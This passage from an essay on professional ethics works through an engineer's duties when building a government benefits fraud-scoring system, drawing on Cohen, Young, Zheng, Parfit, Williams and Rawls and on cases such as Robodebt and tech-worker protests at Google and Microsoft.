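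This is why Cohen thought that just laws need an ethos to guide the choices they leave open. More laws can't replace that ethos, because nobody could check whether each person had asked for more pay than she needed, and people would lose much of their freedom if they constantly had to consult such rules. Similarly, an agency can demand a report on a software system's error rates, but it can't write a rule for every small decision Ruth makes about missing records or unusual jobs.

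In *Where the Action Is*, Cohen offers some evidence that attitudes affect pay. In 1988 top executives earned 6.5 times as much as production workers in West Germany and 17.5 times as much in the United States. Cohen doubted that the smaller gap had made German industry less productive, and he thought a more egalitarian ethos had raised the lowest wages. The comparison is suggestive at best, since German unions and company law also differed from American ones.

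Cohen was more cautious about blaming individuals. He thought that following accepted practice doesn't excuse people, since they still have a choice, but that it is equally mistaken to condemn them as if upbringing and social pressure had played no part or behaving differently required no sacrifice. He placed some hope in "moral pioneers", who make new behavior easier for others to adopt. For example, the first people to sort their household waste seemed eccentric, but later it became awkward not to do it. An engineer who refuses to hand over a model without its error rates might have the same effect on her profession, unless employers replace her.

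### One set of principles or two

Cohen's argument is part of a wider dispute over whether institutional design and personal conduct need different kinds of principle at the most basic level. *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice* (Farrelly 2005) calls the view that they do "dualism".

Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, rejects dualism but grants that institutions are useful because they make justice less of a burden on individuals. A tax system can support poor families more reliably than millions of taxpayers each looking for someone to help. But on his view, this practical reason for having institutions doesn't show that they need fundamental principles of their own. If the tax system fails, the families' poverty is still the taxpayers' concern.

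Pogge separates our responsibilities for the institutions we share from our responsibilities for how we act within them. For instance, a woman can insist that her country's laws give every child's interests equal weight and still spend her own money on a bicycle for her daughter.

This disagreement seems to matter more for how Ruth spends her salary than for how she does her job. When she chooses the software's threshold for flagging a claimant, she is helping to design an institution, so even Pogge's division counts the choice as one of her responsibilities for institutions. She can't treat it as a private matter like the bicycle. Murphy and Pogge are more likely to disagree about whether she should also give money to claimants whom the agency has failed. Brian Berkey's argument on the Blog of the APA supports Murphy here. If people can have duties of justice to reduce injustice directly,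 Ruth might owe claimants some evening help with their appeals.

### Responsibility when nobody did wrong

On Rawls's view, Ruth has a duty to support just institutions, but much of the injustice around her comes from people who are already following the rules. Iris Marion Young called this structural injustice. Himmelreich and Lim retell Young's story of Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer has bought her building. She can't afford to live near her work, so she finds an apartment 45 minutes away and buys a car for the commute. Then the new landlord asks for three months' rent in advance. Sandy has spent her savings on the car, so she and her children may become homeless. The developer, the landlords and the lenders may all have acted legally and treated her politely.

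In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young argued that the ordinary idea of liability doesn't suit such cases. Assigning liability means finding the person whose wrongful act caused a harm, usually judging wrongfulness by the accepted rules. This works well when a manager hides a dangerous defect. In Sandy's case, a search for a culprit would find nobody and leave the housing market unchanged.

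Young proposed that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility concerns what people should do next rather than their liability for past actions. It requires them to question the accepted rules, and they can usually meet it only by acting together. Young reserved liability for wrongdoers, so an official who lied to keep an unlawful scheme running would still be liable.

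Because this makes very many people responsible for very many things, Young suggested four considerations to help them decide where to act:

- **Power.** People should concentrate on processes they can influence. Ruth has more influence over the threshold than over the rule that stops payments, and for the head of the agency it is the other way around.
- **Privilege.** People who benefit from an unjust process can often afford to change their behavior. Ruth earns a good salary from the agency's contract.
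- **Interest.** The people whom the process harms have the strongest interest in ending it. Young thought that they share the responsibility too, partly because they understand the problem best.
- **Collective ability.** Some people already belong to a group that can act, such as a union, a professional association or a claimants' organization.

The third consideration implies that Ana shares responsibility for reforming the agency that wronged her. That may seem harsh, but Young didn't mean that Ana was to blame, and campaigners who left claimants out might well ask for the wrong things. Still, it would be unreasonable to expect as much of Ana as of Ruth, who has a steady income and access to the test results.

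The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, disagreed with her about blame. Young wanted to avoid it because it makes people defensive. Nussbaum replied that responsibility for the future becomes, over time, responsibility for the past. If Ruth ought to raise the problem in January and has done nothing by December, she has failed in her responsibility. Otherwise people could neglect their responsibilities forever without being at fault. Nussbaum is right, and Young's account can accommodate her point, because we can blame Ruth for her silence without accusing her of creating the agency's rules.

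The philosopher Robin Zheng thought that Young's account gave individuals too little guidance. In a 2018 article she proposed that people are responsible for structural injustice through their social roles, such as parent, colleague, employer or citizen. Social structures consist largely of what people expect of one another in these roles, so people can change a structure by changing how they perform their roles. For example, a teacher can change how a school treats poor pupils by grading differently and by choosing whom to encourage, without first reforming the school system.

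For Ruth, this makes the abstract duty more specific. As an engineer she can insist on proper tests, as a colleague she can back others who raise concerns, and as a citizen she can write to her representative. The Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code of ethics already requires computing professionals to report signs of risk that might lead to harm. It adds that they may need to blow the whistle if their leaders don't act, but that misguided reports can do harm too.

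Roles can also come from the structures that need changing. In a company that defines a good engineer as one who ships on time, Ruth would perform her role perfectly by keeping quiet. Zheng therefore appeals to each person's own ideal of the role, which may go beyond what an employer expects. This lets engineers criticize the role as it stands, but two sincere engineers may have opposite ideals.

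### An engineer and a fraud score

Ruth has five main options, and she can combine several of them. The table assumes that a higher threshold would reduce wrongful flags from 300 to 180 a year, and that replacing her would take three months.

| Option | What it might achieve | What it might cost her |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | 120 fewer wrongful flags a year | Extra work and perhaps a missed deadline |
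| Disclose | An auditor or legislator learns about the wrongful flags and the eight-week stops | Little for an internal memo, possibly her job for a leak |
| Refuse | A three-month delay | Reassignment or dismissal |
| Organize | Pressure on the company and the agency to keep paying people during checks | Time, and some risk of dismissal |
| Resign | The same delay, and perhaps some publicity | Her income and her influence over the score |

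All the views above support an open attempt to redesign the software. With the higher threshold, claimants would miss 960 fewer weeks of payments a year. The software would also miss some fraud, so Ruth should show the agency both figures and let it choose. She can also add a field for evidence in the claimant's favor. But each year 180 people would still lose eight weeks' income because of a rule that Ruth didn't write and can't change.

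She can, however, tell the agency what the rule will do. Writing a memo would burden her so little that Rawls's duty requires it on either wording, and so does Gabriel's duty to test and explain. If the agency ignores her, she could go to an auditor or an ombudsman, and only then to a journalist. Each step is riskier for her than the last, and none is certain to work. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Centrelink, warned her superiors in 2017 that Robodebt was producing false debts, and the scheme continued for more than two years. Legal protection for people who raise such warnings is patchy. Since January 2026 a California law has protected some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but a faulty benefits score is unlikely to count as one.

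Young's account gives Ruth a reason to involve other people before she goes further alone. Ten engineers who ask their company to raise the payment rule with the agency are harder to ignore or dismiss than one. If they work with a claimants' group, they may also learn that claimants fear the eight-week stop more than the flag.

Whether Ruth should refuse depends on how bad the project is. If the agency is broadly fair and willing to correct its mistakes, she may do more good by staying, and Rawls's limit on personal sacrifice means she need not give up her job to improve the agency's rules. If the agency has adopted a method it knows is unlawful, as Robodebt's averaging was, she would be helping to take money from people who owe nothing. Her duty not to harm them gives her a strong reason to refuse, and to resign if the company won't give her other work. Someone who stays because she can't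 otherwise pay her rent still takes part in a wrong, but Cohen's caution about blame seems especially apt in her case.

### Someone else will build it

Engineers often say that refusing is pointless because the company will hire someone else. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he turns it down, it will go to a man who will pursue the work with more enthusiasm. A utilitarian would tell George to accept, but Williams thought this advice ignored the difference between what George does and what he fails to prevent.

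Ruth can estimate the consequences of leaving. A three-month delay would spare about 75 people a wrongful flag. But if her replacement is less careful and the score wrongly flags 400 people a year instead of 300, the extra errors would cancel that gain nine months after the launch. Her departure would do even more damage if she could have persuaded the agency to accept the higher threshold.

The argument that someone else would do the work anyway gives a designer a good reason to stay on a flawed project that she can improve, but it is a much weaker defense of work that is wrong in itself. Any programmer who wrote the code that averaged people's incomes for Robodebt could have said that another programmer would have written it, but the debts would have been false whoever wrote it.

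### One contribution makes no difference

On a large team, Ruth might think that nothing she does alone will change the result. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this kind of reasoning is mistaken. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that imperceptibly worsens the pain of each of a thousand victims. Together the presses cause agony, and each torturer acts wrongly by taking part.

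A small chance of making a large difference can also be worth taking. Suppose the company will ask the agency to keep paying people during checks if at least 200 employees sign a letter, and that the agency will agree. Ruth has no idea how many others will sign, and thinks every number from 0 to 999 is equally likely. Her signature decides the outcome only if exactly 199 others sign, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance. In that case, claimants avoid 2,400 weeks without payments each year, so signing, which takes her a minute, saves an average of 2.4 weeks of somebody's income a year.

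Real managers don't have such a precise threshold, and Ruth would be guessing at the odds, so the calculation shows only that a tiny chance isn't automatically negligible. In any case, software engineers often have more individual influence than the objection implies. One person may choose the threshold, and moving it affects 120 people a year.

### The duty asks too much

Losing a job harms some engineers more than others. An American with savings and a working spouse may manage six months without a salary. A colleague on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another employer to sponsor her, change her status or leave the country. Rawls's limit on personal sacrifice allows for this difference, since an act that does little harm to one engineer may ruin another.

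A different complaint is that conscientious people end up doing everyone else's share. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Murphy (2000) argues that the problem with utilitarianism is its unfairness to people who comply when others don't, and he treats the duty to help others as a collective one. Suppose that persuading the agency to change its rule would take 100 hours, and each of ten engineers should give 10. If eight of them do nothing, Murphy's approach suggests that the other two still owe 10 hours each, not 50.

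Murphy's limit is fair to the two engineers but not much help to the claimants, because 20 hours won't change the rule. It is also disturbing in emergencies. If two children are drowning and the only other bystander walks away, few people would say that I may leave after rescuing one. Murphy was writing about the duty to benefit others, and his limit suits that duty better than it suits cases where people help to cause harm. It isn't acceptable for Ruth to build part of something unlawful just because her colleagues build their parts. For reforms beyond her own work, Rawls's test seems more sensible. If 50 hours would be only a small burden for her, her colleagues' laziness is a reason to resent them but not to leave claimants without income.

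### Nobody elected the engineers

Many people would worry that an engineer who acted on all this advice would be replacing the legislature's idea of justice with her own. Ruth has no right to do that, because voters choose the legislature, and it decides who gets benefits and how strictly to police them. If she secretly raised the threshold to spare 120 people a year, a colleague who thought benefits too generous could lower it just as secretly, and the public would not know about either change.

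The objection is decisive against secret redesign, but it has less force against the other options. Ruth doesn't impose anything on voters by telling an auditor what her tests found, because the auditor and the legislature can then decide what to do. She doesn't impose anything by refusing either, since the agency can hire someone else. When an agency breaks the law, as the Australian government did, the person who reports it is defending the legislature's decision against officials who ignored it.

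Someone also has to choose a threshold, and the statute probably doesn't mention one. If Ruth keeps quiet and uses the software's default, she has still made a choice for the public. The better course is to ask the agency to decide and record its reasons. Gabriel cites the political theorist of technology Langdon Winner for the further view that citizens should have a chance to influence any technology whose impact is great enough.

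Leaking confidential documents is harder to justify because it may break the law. The extract *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience* limits Rawls's theory of lawbreaking as protest to a nearly just society with a legitimate democratic government, in which some serious injustices still occur. Elsewhere, Rawls requires the protest to be public and, normally, legal appeals to have failed first. An engineer who leaks files after writing to the agency, the auditor and the ombudsman is in a stronger position than one who immediately sends them to a newspaper. Either may also have to accept the legal consequences.

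### What engineers can change inside firms

The philosophical accounts assume that engineers have some room to act, and interviews suggest that they often have little. In 2021 Bogdana Rakova and colleagues reported on interviews with 26 people who worked on responsible AI in 19 organizations. They found that this work was often reactive and depended on individuals who took it on for little reward, because companies judged their performance by other measures. Sanna Ali and colleagues reported in 2023 that staff whose job was AI ethics had trouble getting attention before product launches. These staff also struggled to express their concerns as numbers, lost their contacts whenever the company reorganized its teams, and took on considerable personal risk when they raised problems.

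In another study published in 2023, David Gray Widder and colleagues asked a wider group of software workers about their ethical concerns, surveying 115 and interviewing 21. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist. Many could identify a problem but lacked the power to resolve it, because they feared for their jobs or their employer had no incentive to listen. The researchers concluded that engineers need collective power more than help noticing problems. In a later study, Widder and colleagues had teams play a game designed to prompt discussion of AI ethics. They found that the game was unlikely to change products directly, though it might help people find colleagues who shared their worries.

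Interviews can't establish how common these experiences are, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. But the findings fit Ruth's case. She could probably improve the error rate, which her managers can measure, more easily than she could get them to question a client's payment rule.

Campaigns by technology workers have sometimes achieved more. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But the program continued with other contractors, including the data company Palantir, and in February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles. That April the Financial Times reported that about 300 Google DeepMind employees in London were trying to join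 a union, partly in response.

Workers have lost their jobs over other protests. Google dismissed about 50 people, by the organizers' count, after sit-ins in April 2024 against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. Microsoft employees campaigned against the company's work for the Israeli military. In August 2025, the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft fired several protesters that month over sit-ins and other demonstrations. In September it cut off some of the unit's services but kept other Israeli contracts. The company credited the Guardian's reporting, so it is hard to tell how much the employees influenced the decision.

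All these campaigns concerned military work, which attracts far more publicity than a benefits score. Their results also differed. Google could abandon its principle as easily as it had adopted it, whereas Microsoft's decision immediately took services away from a particular customer. Ruth and her colleagues might therefore do better to ask for a clause in the agency's contract that keeps payments going during checks than for a company statement about fairness. If the agency agreed to the clause, claimants could point to it when an official stopped their money.
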